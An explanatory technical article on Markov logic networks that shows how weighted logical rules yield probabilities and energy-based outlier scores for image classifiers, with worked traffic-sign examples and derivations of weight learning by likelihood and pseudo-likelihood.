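# Markov logic networks as a scoring model: how weighted rules turn violations into an energy or outlier score

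## What is a Markov logic network?

A Markov logic network is a set of rules in first-order logic, each with a numerical weight. Given a finite set of objects, the rules and weights determine a probability for every possible state of those objects. Breaking a rule with positive weight makes a state less probable but not impossible, and the probability falls further with a larger weight or more violations. Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos, computer scientists at the University of Washington, developed Markov logic networks in the early 2000s to combine logic, which expresses general knowledge compactly, with probability, which allows exceptions. They first tried them on databases, for instance to predict which professor advises which student. Researchers have since applied them to neural networks as well. If an image classifier's outputs break several heavily weighted rules, the image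 may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Rules and possible worlds

First-order logic describes a situation through objects and predicates. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of objects, such as Smokes(x), Red(x) or Friends(x, y). A rule connects predicates, usually for all objects. For example, Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x) means "for every x, if x smokes then x has cancer". Papers in the field also use "formula", "clause" or "constraint" for roughly the same thing as a rule. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the smoking rule holds for every non-smoker, with or without cancer.

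A grounding is a predicate or rule with particular objects in place of its variables. Smokes(Anna) is a grounding of a predicate, and Smokes(Anna) ⇒ Cancer(Anna) is a grounding of a rule. A possible world assigns true or false to every grounded predicate. With two people, Anna and Bob, and the predicates Smokes, Cancer and Friends, there are eight grounded predicates, four of them from Friends because it takes ordered pairs. Each can be true or false, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible worlds.

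In a purely logical rule base, a world that breaks even one rule has probability zero, as Richardson and Domingos (2006) point out in *Markov logic networks*. Under the rule that smoking causes cancer, a single smoker without cancer makes the actual world impossible, just as a million would. Their sample rules (friends of friends are friends, friendless people smoke, smoking causes cancer, friends have similar smoking habits) are all false as universal statements, but each contains useful information.

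Contradictions cause even more trouble. A rule base entails a statement if the statement is true in every world that satisfies the base. When two rules contradict each other, no world satisfies the base, so no statement can fail this test, and the base entails both "Anna smokes" and "Anna does not smoke". Richardson and Domingos ran into this in practice when they asked four members of their department to write down rules about how it worked, such as "students are not professors" and "a student has at most one advisor". The merged base of 96 rules was inconsistent.

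### Attaching weights

The probabilistic half of the formalism is the Markov network, a model of the joint distribution of a set of variables. In its log-linear form it consists of features fⱼ, which are functions of the state x of the variables, and a weight wⱼ for each feature:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x))

Each feature here is either 0 or 1. A feature with value 1 multiplies the unnormalised probability of the state by e to the power of its weight, and a feature with value 0 leaves it unchanged. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the exponential term over all possible states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The network also has a graph, with a node for every variable and an edge between variables that interact directly. An older way of specifying such a model lists a number for every joint state of each cluster of connected variables. This list grows exponentially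 with the number of variables in the cluster, but a logical feature can often replace all of it.

Richardson and Domingos define a Markov logic network as a set of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), where Fᵢ is a rule and wᵢ a real number. Together with a finite set of constants, the names of the objects, it produces an ordinary Markov network by two steps:

- Every grounding of every predicate becomes a node, with value 1 if the grounded predicate is true and 0 otherwise.
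- Every grounding of every rule becomes a feature, with value 1 if the grounded rule is true and 0 otherwise. Its weight is the weight of the rule.

Since all groundings of a rule share one weight, the sum over features reduces to a count. If nᵢ(x) is the number of true groundings of rule i in world x, then

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

In the sample network, the rule that smoking causes cancer has weight 1.5. Suppose Anna and Bob both smoke. A world in which only one of them has cancer is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times less probable than an otherwise identical world in which both do. If neither has cancer, the factor is e^3, or about 20. The probability falls with each additional exception. Richardson and Domingos contrast this with an earlier proposal by Mark Paskin, from 2002, under which a world with one exception to a universal rule was as unlikely as a world made up entirely of exceptions.

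The rules and weights are a template that determines a distribution only when combined with a set of objects, and each set gives a different network. Adding a third person to Anna and Bob raises the number of grounded predicates from 8 to 15 and the number of worlds from 256 to 32,768. The university department's database had 2,707 constants and 4,106,841 possible grounded predicates, of which 3,380 were true.

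If every weight is zero, all worlds are equally probable, as *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) notes. A negative weight on a rule is equivalent to a positive weight on its negation. An infinite weight makes a rule hard, which means that it cannot be violated. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) allows infinite weights in its definition. Ordinary logic is a limiting case of Markov logic. Richardson and Domingos prove that if the rules are jointly satisfiable and all have the same weight, then as that weight grows without limit, the distribution becomes uniform over the worlds that satisfy every rule, and a statement follows from the rules exactly when its probability tends to 1.

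Rules with finite weights can contradict each other without making the model fail. Suppose the rule "x smokes" has weight 2 and the rule "x does not smoke" has weight 1. For one person, the two possible worlds have unnormalised probabilities e^2 and e^1, so the person smokes with probability 0.73. Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, describe this as weighing the evidence on both sides. Richardson and Domingos tested the inconsistent rules from the university department by using them to predict who advises whom, given all the other facts. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect predictor. The weighted rules scored 0.215, which is low but well above the 0.059 that the same rules scored under pure logic. Because no world satisfied all the rules, the pure-logic test had to use the worlds that satisfied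 as many grounded rules as possible.

### One rule, one object, four worlds

The smallest useful example in the 2006 paper has one rule, R(x) ⇒ S(x), with weight w, and one object, A. The two grounded predicates, R(A) and S(A), can each be true or false, which gives four possible worlds. The rule's single grounding, R(A) ⇒ S(A), is false in the world where R(A) is true and S(A) is false, and true in the other three.

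Each of the three compliant worlds has n(x) = 1 and an unnormalised probability of e^w. The violating world has n(x) = 0 and an unnormalised probability of e^0 = 1. The partition function is the sum of these four unnormalised probabilities, Z = 3e^w + 1, so the violating world has probability 1/(3e^w + 1) and each compliant world has probability e^w/(3e^w + 1).

To find the probability of S(A) given R(A), keep only the two worlds in which R(A) is true. Their unnormalised probabilities are e^w, where S(A) is true, and 1, where it is false. Z cancels, which leaves

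P(S(A) | R(A)) = e^w/(e^w + 1) = 1/(1 + e^−w)

| Weight w | Violating world | Each compliant world | P(S(A) given R(A)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.297 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.328 | 0.953 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |

At weight 0 the rule has no effect. At weight 1 a world that satisfies the rule is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the one that violates it, and at weight 3 it is about 20 times as probable. The last row recovers the logical inference from R to S. Counting broken groundings instead of true ones gives the same distribution, and their weighted sum is then the world's energy.

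Raising the weight of an "if R then S" rule makes R less likely, as well as making S more likely where R holds. In the example, the rule is satisfied in both worlds where R(A) is false, but in only one of the two where R(A) is true. As the weight rises from 0 to 3, the probability of R(A) with no evidence falls from 0.50 to 0.34.

Three assumptions guarantee that the number of worlds is finite and the distribution is unique. First, different constants name different objects (unique names). Second, the only objects are those that can be named using the network's constants and functions (closed domain). Third, the value of every function, such as MotherOf(x), is known for every argument and is itself one of those objects. Richardson and Domingos show how to relax each assumption as long as the domain stays finite. For example, an equality predicate lets a model represent uncertainty about whether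 two names refer to the same object, which is needed for removing duplicates from a database.

### Where the formalism came from

The immediate forerunner was the relational Markov network, which Taskar, Abbeel and Koller introduced in *Discriminative Probabilistic Models for Relational Data* in 2002. They wanted to classify web pages by topic, and because linked pages tend to share a topic, it helps to label all the pages together. Links between web pages often form cycles, which Markov networks allow but Bayesian networks do not. Taskar and colleagues used a database query to select, for example, every pair of linked pages, and attached the same potential (a table of compatibility values) to each pair. They could then apply a single template to any collection of pages.

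Richardson and Domingos began work on Markov logic in 2003. They replaced the database queries with first-order logic and allowed uncertainty about relations, such as whether a link exists, as well as about the attributes of individual objects. Domingos (2004) presented the idea in an invited conference talk, *Learning, Logic, and Probability*. The journal *Machine Learning* received the full paper in August 2004 and published it online in January 2006. In 2019 Domingos and Lowd called Markov logic the most widely used approach to unifying logical and statistical AI, though Domingos had a stake in that judgement as one of its inventors. Theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 still start from the original definition, with small changes such as a restriction to non-negative weights.

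### The vocabulary of classifier monitoring

An image classifier is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called logits, one per class. The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier produces a prediction for any image, even if the object shown belongs to none of the training classes, and it can assign a high probability to a wrong class. Inputs from the distribution that supplied the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD).

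A detector tries to tell the two apart by computing an outlier score D(x), which is higher for inputs that look less familiar, and flagging the input if D(x) reaches a threshold τ. A simple baseline uses the negative of the classifier's highest softmax probability, so low confidence gives a high score. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, instead compute the score from weighted rules, such as that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. Separate neural networks, called concept classifiers, predict the image's class, colour and shape. The image is the only object in the domain, so every rule has a single grounding and every nᵢ is 0 or 1, as in the four-world example.

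Two figures dominate the evaluation of detectors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution (ID) input, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC covers all thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a single threshold without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show that detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how much a small shift of the threshold reduces their performance.

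FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. In the version that *In or Out?* (2023) sets out, the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, and FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. Lower is better. Papers differ on which class is "positive", however. *MorphSNN* (2026), for instance, sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that these are different metrics with the same name.

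The difference can be large for scores built from rules, because such scores take few distinct values and ties are common. Suppose a detector registers only whether an image breaks any rule, and that 98% of ID images break none while 70% of OOD images break at least one. Its AUROC is 84%. Under the first definition its FPR95 is 30%, the share of OOD images that break no rule. Under the second it is 100%, because flagging every image that breaks a rule catches only 70% of the OOD images, and reaching 95% requires flagging every image. PyTorch-OOD, a software library that Kirchheim helped to develop, uses the second definition in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*.

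## How does a broken rule raise the energy?

The formula for a world's probability adds up the weights of the groundings that hold. A score for faults has to grow with the groundings that fail, so the derivation starts by counting those instead. Suppose that rule i has Gᵢ groundings over a given set of objects and that world x breaks vᵢ(x) of them. Every grounding is either true or false, so nᵢ(x) = Gᵢ − vᵢ(x), and the exponent in the formula becomes

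Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ − Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(x)

The total Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ, C for short, depends on the rules and the number of objects, but every world over those objects has the same C. The remaining sum is the energy, E(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(x). Substituting it gives

P(x) = (e^C/Z) exp(−E(x))

The factor e^C/Z is also the same for every world, so P(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)). In the earlier example with one rule and one object, the violating world has energy w and the other three have energy 0, so the unnormalised probabilities are e^−w, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing e^−w by their sum gives e^−w/(3 + e^−w), which equals 1/(3e^w + 1), the result from the original form.

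For two worlds x and y over the same objects, the factor e^C/Z cancels:

P(x)/P(y) = exp(E(y) − E(x))

The difference in energy between two worlds therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities, which can be calculated without Z. One extra violation of a rule with weight w, with everything else unchanged, divides the probability by e^w. Kirchheim and Ortmeier report a weight of about 4.89 for their rule about stop signs, so breaking it once divides the probability by e^4.89, or about 133. The score in their outlier detector, −Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x), equals E(x) − C, so it ranks images in the same order as the energy.

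A single mistake can break several groundings. Niu, Ré and colleagues (2011) give the example of sorting research papers by topic in *Tuffy*, their system for running large Markov logic networks inside a database. One of their rules, with weight 5, is that if a paper is in categories c1 and c2, then c1 and c2 are the same. They interpret the weight to mean that a paper is at least e^5 times more likely to have one category than several. "At least" is right because a paper filed under both databases and AI breaks the rule twice, once for each order of the two categories. Its energy is 10, and a paper with three categories has an energy of 30.

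Several authors describe Markov logic in terms of penalties. Niu and colleagues define the "cost" of a world as the total weight of its violated groundings and set its probability to exp(−cost)/Z. *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic* (2015) describes a weight as a penalty on worlds that violate the formula, although its probability equation sums the weights of the true groundings. It also equates a fully grounded network with a theory in penalty logic, an older formalism that assigns a penalty to each violated formula. In *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI*, Domingos, Kok and colleagues (2006) instead treat weights as rewards and look for the world with the greatest total weight of satisfied clauses, which is also the world of lowest energy.

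*Computing LPMLN Using ASP and MLN Solvers* (Lee, Talsania and Wang, 2017) proves that the two forms agree for LPMLN, a logic-programming language that weights its rules as Markov logic does. In one example, "Jo is a resident bird" has weight 2, "Jo is a migratory bird" has weight 1, and a hard rule forbids both at once. The three remaining states are resident, migratory and neither, with energies of 1, 2 and 3. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so each extra unit of energy divides the probability by e.

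The penalty form also has practical advantages. Lee and colleagues point out that adding a trivial rule, such as "x is red or x is not red", raises the reward of every world but leaves every penalty unchanged. The penalty form also makes hard rules, which have infinite weight, easier to handle. Only the worlds that break such a rule have infinite energy and hence probability zero, whereas in the reward form satisfying the rule makes the exponent infinite, so even worlds that obey it need special treatment.

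### Four traffic signs in order

Because the energy is a sum, it splits into one contribution per rule. Take three rules about traffic signs, with weights invented for this example:

- If x is a stop sign, then x is red (weight 3).
- If x is a stop sign, then x is an octagon (weight 4).
- If x is an octagon, then x is a stop sign (weight 2).

Suppose concept classifiers assign a class, a colour and a shape to each of four images. Each image contains one object, so a rule adds either nothing or its full weight to the energy.

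| Reported concepts | Stop sign ⇒ red | Stop sign ⇒ octagon | Octagon ⇒ stop sign | Energy | Times less probable than the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, red, octagon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yield sign, red, octagon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Stop sign, blue, octagon | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Stop sign, blue, circle | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1,097 |

The energies from broken rules add up, so the blue, circular stop sign has an energy of 3 + 4 = 7. The corresponding probability factors multiply, making it less probable than a proper stop sign by a factor of e^3 × e^4. Its row shows how much each violation contributed to the score, with 3 for the colour and 4 for the shape.

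The breakdown shows how much each rule adds to the score, but not why a rule was broken. "If x is a stop sign, then x is an octagon" is logically equivalent to "if x is not an octagon, then x is not a stop sign", so a violation does not single out the class or the shape as the problem. It adds 4 to the score whether the object is strange, the class network mistook another sign for a stop sign, or the shape network misread an octagon.

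Overlapping rules also each add their full weight when broken. If someone added the rule "a stop sign is not a circle" with weight 4, the last image's energy would rise from 7 to 11, although nothing new is wrong with it. Weights set by hand therefore need some care when two rules express nearly the same fact.

### Rules that do not apply

Suppose the classifiers label an image as a blue, triangular speed-limit sign. No such sign exists on German roads, yet the image's energy is 0, the same as that of a flawless stop sign. Both stop-sign rules and the octagon rule have a false "if" part, so all three hold vacuously and add no energy. A stop-sign rule can raise the energy only of images that the class network classifies as stop signs. An energy of 0 can therefore mean either that an image satisfied every rule that applied to it or that no rule applied.

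Writing rules for the other signs as well closes the gap in the speed-limit example. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do this for a German benchmark with 43 classes of sign, using 43 rules that give each class its usual colour and shape. But the class network picks exactly one class for each image, so the rules for the other 42 classes always hold vacuously. An image can therefore break at most one rule, and its energy is either 0 or the weight of the rule for the predicted class. The score cannot build up from several small faults as it does in the table above.

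Rules that run in the other direction, from shape or colour to class, add more terms to the energy. One of these, "If x is an octagon, then x is a stop sign", is the only rule in the invented set that the octagonal yield sign breaks.

### What a negative weight does

With a negative weight, each broken grounding lowers the energy. Niu and colleagues give the rule "paper p is about networking" a weight of −1. A paper on another topic breaks the rule, which reduces the energy by 1 and makes the world e times more probable. The rule therefore acts as a mild default assumption that a paper is not about networking. Kirchheim and Ortmeier note that, in an outlier score, breaking such a rule can make an image look more familiar.

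Conventions for negative weights differ, which changes the energy values but not the model. *Tuffy* counts a grounding with negative weight as violated when it is true, and adds the absolute value of the weight to the energy. A networking paper then has energy 1 and any other paper has energy 0, whereas the definition above gives 0 and −1. The difference between the two papers is 1 under both conventions. In the *Tuffy* version, energy is never negative, so a world with energy 0 is certain to be among the most probable.

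The same change of sign explains why some theorists allow only non-negative weights. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) remark in *Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network* that negative weights would add no new distributions, since a positive weight on the negated rule has the same effect. But the negation of an implication can be surprising. The negation of "if x is a stop sign, then x is an octagon" is "x is a stop sign and x is not an octagon". A weight of −4 on the implication therefore makes the model favour stop signs that are not octagons over everything else, including all signs that are not stop signs.

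### One rule or two clauses

The single rule "a stop sign is red and octagonal" is logically equivalent to the pair "a stop sign is red" and "a stop sign is octagonal", but the two versions can give different energies. A single rule of weight w is either true or false of an image, so a blue octagon, a red circle and a blue circle each break it once and have an energy of w. Kirchheim and Ortmeier write their stop-sign rule as a single rule.

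Many programs for Markov logic first rewrite each rule as a set of clauses, each made of statements joined only by "or". Richardson and Domingos divide the rule's weight equally among its clauses. If the rule "a stop sign is red and octagonal" has weight w, it becomes "x is not a stop sign, or x is red" and "x is not a stop sign, or x is an octagon", each with weight w/2. A stop sign that breaks one clause adds w/2 to the energy, and it adds the full w only if it breaks both.

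| Stop sign reported as | One rule, weight 4.89 | Two clauses, weight 2.445 each |
|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | 0 | 0 |
| Blue octagon | 4.89 | 2.445 |
| Red circle | 4.89 | 2.445 |
| Blue circle | 4.89 | 4.89 |

When the stop-sign rule is split, the blue octagon's probability falls by a factor of about 11.5 instead of 133. Splitting can also change the order of images. An image that breaks another rule, with weight 3, scores below the blue octagon when the stop-sign rule is whole and above it when the rule is split. Two people who enter the same rule and weight into different programs may therefore get different rankings, unless they check whether each program splits rules.

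Splitting a rule's weight equally between its clauses works well when the rule has two separate requirements, but less well for "if two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does". This rule also becomes two clauses, one violated when only the first friend smokes and the other when only the second does. No pair of friends can violate both, so halving the weight halves the penalty for every mismatch. In their sample network, Richardson and Domingos give each clause the full weight of 1.1.

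Clauses can also reproduce the penalty of the unsplit rule if one of them has a negative weight. Suppose "a stop sign is red" and "a stop sign is octagonal" each have the full weight w, and "a stop sign is red or octagonal" has weight −w. A stop sign with one fault violates only one clause, which adds w to the energy. A stop sign with both faults violates all three, which adds w + w − w = w. The third clause is a sensible statement about stop signs, and its negative weight only corrects for double counting, so whether a weight is positive or negative doesn't show whether the rule should be believed.

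In *Recursive Random Fields*, Lowd and Domingos point out that Markov logic treats "and" as a matter of degree, but not "or". When a conjunction is split into two rules, a world that breaks both is less probable than one that breaks only one. But the rule "R or S" has the same effect on a world's probability whether one half is true or both are. Likewise, "everyone has at least one friend who smokes" has the same effect whether a person has one such friend or ten. Lowd and Domingos propose using whole weighted networks as the features of a larger one, so that every "and" and "or" becomes a matter of degree.

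### As the weights grow

The proof by Richardson and Domingos that Markov logic turns into ordinary logic as the weights grow is short, and shorter still in terms of energy. Let all rules have the same weight w, and suppose that at least one world satisfies them all. Of the N possible worlds, call M the number that break no rule. Each of these has energy 0 and an unnormalised probability of 1. Every other world breaks at least one grounding, so its energy is at least w and its unnormalised probability is at most e^−w. The ratio of the total probability of the violating worlds to that of the compliant ones is therefore at most

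((N − M)/M) e^−w

For a fixed set of objects, N and M are constant, so the expression goes to zero as w grows. In the limit, the M compliant worlds have all the probability, and because their energies are equal, each has probability 1/M.

With Anna and Bob as the only people and "smokers have cancer" as the only rule, 144 of the 256 possible worlds satisfy the rule. At weight 5, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.52%, and the actual probability is 0.45%. As the weight grows, the probability of any statement that follows from the rule tends to 1, because the statement is true in all 144 worlds, while a statement that does not follow is false in at least one of them, so its probability tends to at most 143/144.

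The argument requires the smallest weight to grow without limit, and giving every rule the same growing weight is the simplest way to do this. The rules' consistency matters more. If they contradict each other, no world has energy 0, and multiplying all the positive weights by an ever larger factor concentrates the probability on the worlds with the lowest energy. With equal weights, these are the worlds that break the fewest groundings.

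### Energies over different numbers of objects

The constant C and the partition function Z cancel only when the worlds being compared contain the same objects. If the rule R(x) ⇒ S(x), with weight 3, applies to several independent objects, each object breaks it with probability 1/(3e^3 + 1), or 1.6%. A world of 20 objects therefore contains 0.3 violations on average, and a world of 1,000 contains 16. An energy of 30, which corresponds to ten violations, would be extremely unlikely in the smaller world but below average in the larger one.

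The probability that no object breaks a rule of this form is (1 + e^(−w)/3)^(−n). It rises to 1 as the weight w grows with the number of objects n fixed, in line with the limit theorem, but falls to 0 as n grows with w fixed. At weight 3 it is 98% for one object, 19% for a hundred and less than one in ten million for a thousand. A world without violations is still more probable than any single world with one, but so many worlds have a few violations that their combined probability is greater. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* proves that the two limits also conflict for rules whose groundings interact, such as a ban on any object being linked to two others at once.

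Even a tiny weight has a large effect if there are enough objects. With a weight of 0.1, an object breaks R(x) ⇒ S(x) with probability 23.2%, compared with 25% without the rule. This difference is too small to detect in ten objects. Among 100,000 objects, the expected counts are about 23,200 and 25,000, with a standard deviation of around 140, so a single world is enough to tell which model produced it. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* proves more generally that, under mild conditions on a rule, any positive weight makes the distribution over large worlds almost entirely separate from the uniform one.

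Interacting objects cause a further problem because the number of groundings that affect one fact grows with the domain. If the only rule is that friends have similar smoking habits, with weight 1.1, and each friendship is counted once, a person whose only friend smokes has a 0.75 probability of smoking. For a person with ten friends who all smoke, the odds of smoking are e^11 to 1, or about 60,000 to 1. A weight that suits a small group can therefore produce near-certainty in a larger one. Mittal, Bhardwaj and Gogate (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, trace such extreme probabilities to learning methods that ignore the size of the domain. They divide each weight by a factor that depends on how many connections the grounded predicates have. On a benchmark about friends and smokers, this predicted better than existing methods when the test domain differed in size from the training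 domain.

Rescaling the weights does not always work. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* reports that Weitkämper examined a different grounded predicate in an example that rescaling had apparently fixed, and found that the predicate's limiting probability still did not depend on the weight. Tousinejad and Koponen studied how the probability of a first-order statement changes as objects are added to networks with one property and one relation. In some networks, every such probability tends to 0 or 1. In others, every probability converges, but some converge to values between 0 and 1. In still others, at least one probability never converges. For some rule sets, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can move a network from one kind of behaviour to another. Dividing the weights by the number of objects removed these complications in the networks they studied, but it also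 made the weights irrelevant in the limit.

Domingos and Lowd are less worried, calling ordinary Markov logic networks "quite robust" in practice to changes in the number of objects. They argue that a much larger domain does not usually bring each object many more relations, and that irrelevant objects cancel out of conditional probabilities. Both points have force. For example, residents of a town of a million people do not each have a million friends. But their article includes no measurements, and the cancellation applies to conditional probabilities, whereas total energy keeps growing with every object that might break a rule.

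A detector that scores each image as one object doesn't have this problem, because every image has the same groundings. The problem arises again when scoring whole street scenes with different numbers of signs. Dividing the energy by the number of signs makes the totals more comparable but hides single faults. If one sign has an energy of 7 and nine others break no rules, the average is only 0.7.

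### Why low energy does not mean common

In a fixed domain, lower energy means higher probability under the model, and the model contains only its rules. The three invented traffic-sign rules can be applied to signs with three classes (stop, yield and speed limit), two colours (red and blue) and three shapes (octagon, triangle and circle). Nine of the 18 possible combinations break no rule, and each has a probability of 10.4%. They include the red, octagonal stop sign and the blue, triangular speed-limit sign. These two have the same probability even if the training data contain thousands of the first and none of the second.

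The model's probability for a whole class can be equally far from the real frequency. These rules give stop signs a total probability of 11%, which comes from counting how many combinations satisfy the rules. Without any rules it would be 33%, because stop signs account for six of the 18 combinations. Neither figure is based on how many stop signs there are on real roads.

A modeller can add rules that consist of a single predicate, with weights that roughly capture how common each property is. Richardson and Domingos found it useful to add such a rule for every predicate, so that the other weights can capture how properties are connected. In the traffic-sign example, a rule "x is not a stop sign" with weight 3 lowers the probability of stop signs from 11% to 0.6%.

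Every stop sign breaks the new rule, so a flawless one now has an energy of 3, while the octagonal yield sign from the table stays at 2. A detector using this energy would treat an ordinary but uncommon sign as more suspicious than a yield sign of the wrong shape.

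## How are the weights learned from data?

The standard approach is to choose the weights that make the observed data as probable as possible. The data are one or more possible worlds, such as a set of images with their class, colour and shape, or a whole database. Richardson and Domingos treat every grounded predicate that is missing from the database as false, which turns the database into a complete world. A single database can be enough because all groundings of a rule share one weight, so each person in the data provides a separate test of a rule about smokers.

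The likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, viewed as a function of the weights. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

ln P(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) − ln Z

When wᵢ increases slightly, the first term grows at the rate nᵢ(x), the number of true groundings of rule i in the data. Z also grows, because it is the sum of exp(Σⱼ wⱼ nⱼ(x′)) over all worlds x′. Differentiating ln Z gives the sum of nᵢ(x′) over all worlds, each weighted by its probability. The gradient is therefore

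∂ ln P(x)/∂wᵢ = nᵢ(x) − Σₓ′ P(x′) nᵢ(x′)

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a rule's weight is the number of true groundings of the rule in the data minus the number expected under the model. Since the total number of groundings is fixed, this difference equals the expected number of violations minus the observed number. Learning therefore raises a rule's weight when the data contain fewer violations than expected and lowers it when they contain more.

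The gradient is zero at the best weights, so the expected and observed counts match for every rule. If 50 of 1,000 people in the data break the smoking rule, worlds drawn from the fitted model contain 50 violations on average. Many distributions meet this condition, and Richardson and Domingos note that the maximum-likelihood distribution is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the closest to uniform.

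The match is guaranteed only for worlds of the same size as the training data, because the effect of a weight can change with the number of objects.

The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so it has no local peaks where a search could get stuck. However, the best weights may not be unique. For example, if the same rule appears twice, the data determine only the sum of its two weights.

### One rule, solved exactly

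With a single rule R(x) ⇒ S(x) and one object per example, the best weight has a closed form. If a share v of the examples break the rule, matching the counts means that the violating world must have probability v:

1/(3e^w + 1) = v, and therefore w = ln((1 − v)/(3v))

| Share of examples that break the rule | Best weight | Probability of a compliant world relative to the violating one |
|---|---|---|
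| 1% | 3.50 | 33 times |
| 25% | 0 | equal |
| 50% | −1.10 | one third |

The weight is zero when 25% of examples violate the rule, because one of the four possible worlds breaks it and a model without the rule makes all four equally probable. A rule that holds in 60% of examples still gets a negative weight, −0.69, because 40% of examples violate it, more than the 25% expected by chance. The chance level depends on the form of the rule. For "if Q and R, then S", only one of eight worlds is a violation, so the chance level is 12.5%.

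A model can match the share of violations and still get other features of the data badly wrong. Suppose R holds in only 2% of examples, and S holds in half of all examples whether or not R does. Then 1% of examples violate the rule R ⇒ S, and its weight is 3.50. The fitted model gives S a probability of 97% when R is true, while the true figure is 50%. Violations are rare because R is rare. With single-predicate rules for R and S added, the model can also match how common each of them is, and the weight of R ⇒ S drops to zero.

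### Rules that the data never break

If no training example breaks the rule, v is zero and the formula gives no finite weight. The model predicts some violations at any finite weight, so the gradient stays positive and the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows. This also happens in other log-linear models. *Estimators for Stochastic "Unification-Based" Grammars*, which is about choosing between possible parses of a sentence, points out that a feature at its maximum throughout the training data has an infinite best weight.

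The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. Richardson and Domingos use a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1, which subtracts w²/2 from the objective for each weight. More generally, a prior with variance σ² subtracts w²/(2σ²). Applied to the likelihood of the one-rule model, the prior with variance 1 gives these weights:

| Training data | 1% of examples break the rule | No example breaks the rule |
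|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 2.28 | 2.55 |
| 10,000 examples | 3.46 | 6.27 |
| Any number, no penalty | 3.50 | infinite |

With 10,000 examples, the penalty hardly affects the weight of the rule that is sometimes broken, but it still determines the weight of the rule that is never broken. With 100 examples, changing the variance from 1 to 100 would raise the latter weight from 2.55 to 6.27. A penalty also shrinks the weights of rules with little data, even if those rules are sound.

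Without a penalty, the weight of a rule that is never broken depends on when training stops. If it starts at zero and follows the average gradient with a step size of 0.1, it reaches about 3.5 after 1,000 steps and 5.8 after 10,000. Training for a fixed number of passes through the data (ten in Kirchheim and Ortmeier) therefore acts as an implicit penalty on such rules.

### Pseudo-likelihood

The expected count in the gradient is a sum over all possible worlds. This sum is short for an image with a few concepts but has 2^4,106,841 terms for the university department's database. Counting the true groundings in the data can also be slow.

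Richardson and Domingos first tried to estimate the expected counts by Gibbs sampling, which generates possible worlds by resampling one grounded predicate at a time. They ran ten chains for 24 hours, about two million steps each, and checked whether the chains had converged to the same distribution. The convergence measure should be close to 1, but it averaged 3.04. Because the sampling has to be repeated as the weights change, they estimated that training would take between 20 and 400 days.

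They switched to pseudo-likelihood, which Julian Besag had proposed in 1975. It replaces the probability of the whole world with the product of the probabilities of its individual facts, each conditional on all the others:

ln P\*(x) = Σₗ ln P(Xₗ = xₗ | all other values in x)

Here Xₗ is a grounded predicate and xₗ its value in the data. Each term compares only two worlds, the data x and a copy x⁽ˡ⁾ in which this one value is flipped. Z cancels, which leaves a function of the energy difference:

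P(Xₗ = xₗ | all other values in x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x) − E(x⁽ˡ⁾)))

Training then runs as follows:

1. For each grounded predicate, count how many true groundings each rule would gain or lose if the value were flipped. These counts do not depend on the weights, so the program computes them only once.
2. Use the current weights to turn the counts into conditional probabilities.
3. For each rule, take the count in the data minus the count expected when a single value is redrawn, and add up these differences over all grounded predicates. The result is the gradient.
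4. Adjust the weights and return to step 2 until they settle.

No step requires inference over the whole model. On the university database, training took 16 minutes in total, including 2.5 minutes for the initial counting.

The weight that maximizes pseudo-likelihood also has a closed form for the one-rule model. If a is the share of examples in which R and S are both true, b the share in which both are false, and c the share in which R is true and S is false, the weight is ln((a + b)/(2c)). Examples with R false and S true don't affect the weight, because flipping either value leaves the rule satisfied. Richardson and Domingos use the same fact to skip most groundings in large databases.

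If the data come from the one-rule model, this formula and the likelihood formula agree as the data grow. *High-dimensional structure learning of binary pairwise Markov networks* (2019) states more generally that, for the networks it studies, pseudo-likelihood is concave and its estimates approach the true parameters with more data. When the rules do not fit the data, the two methods can disagree. In the earlier example where R is rare, pseudo-likelihood gives 3.22 instead of 3.50.

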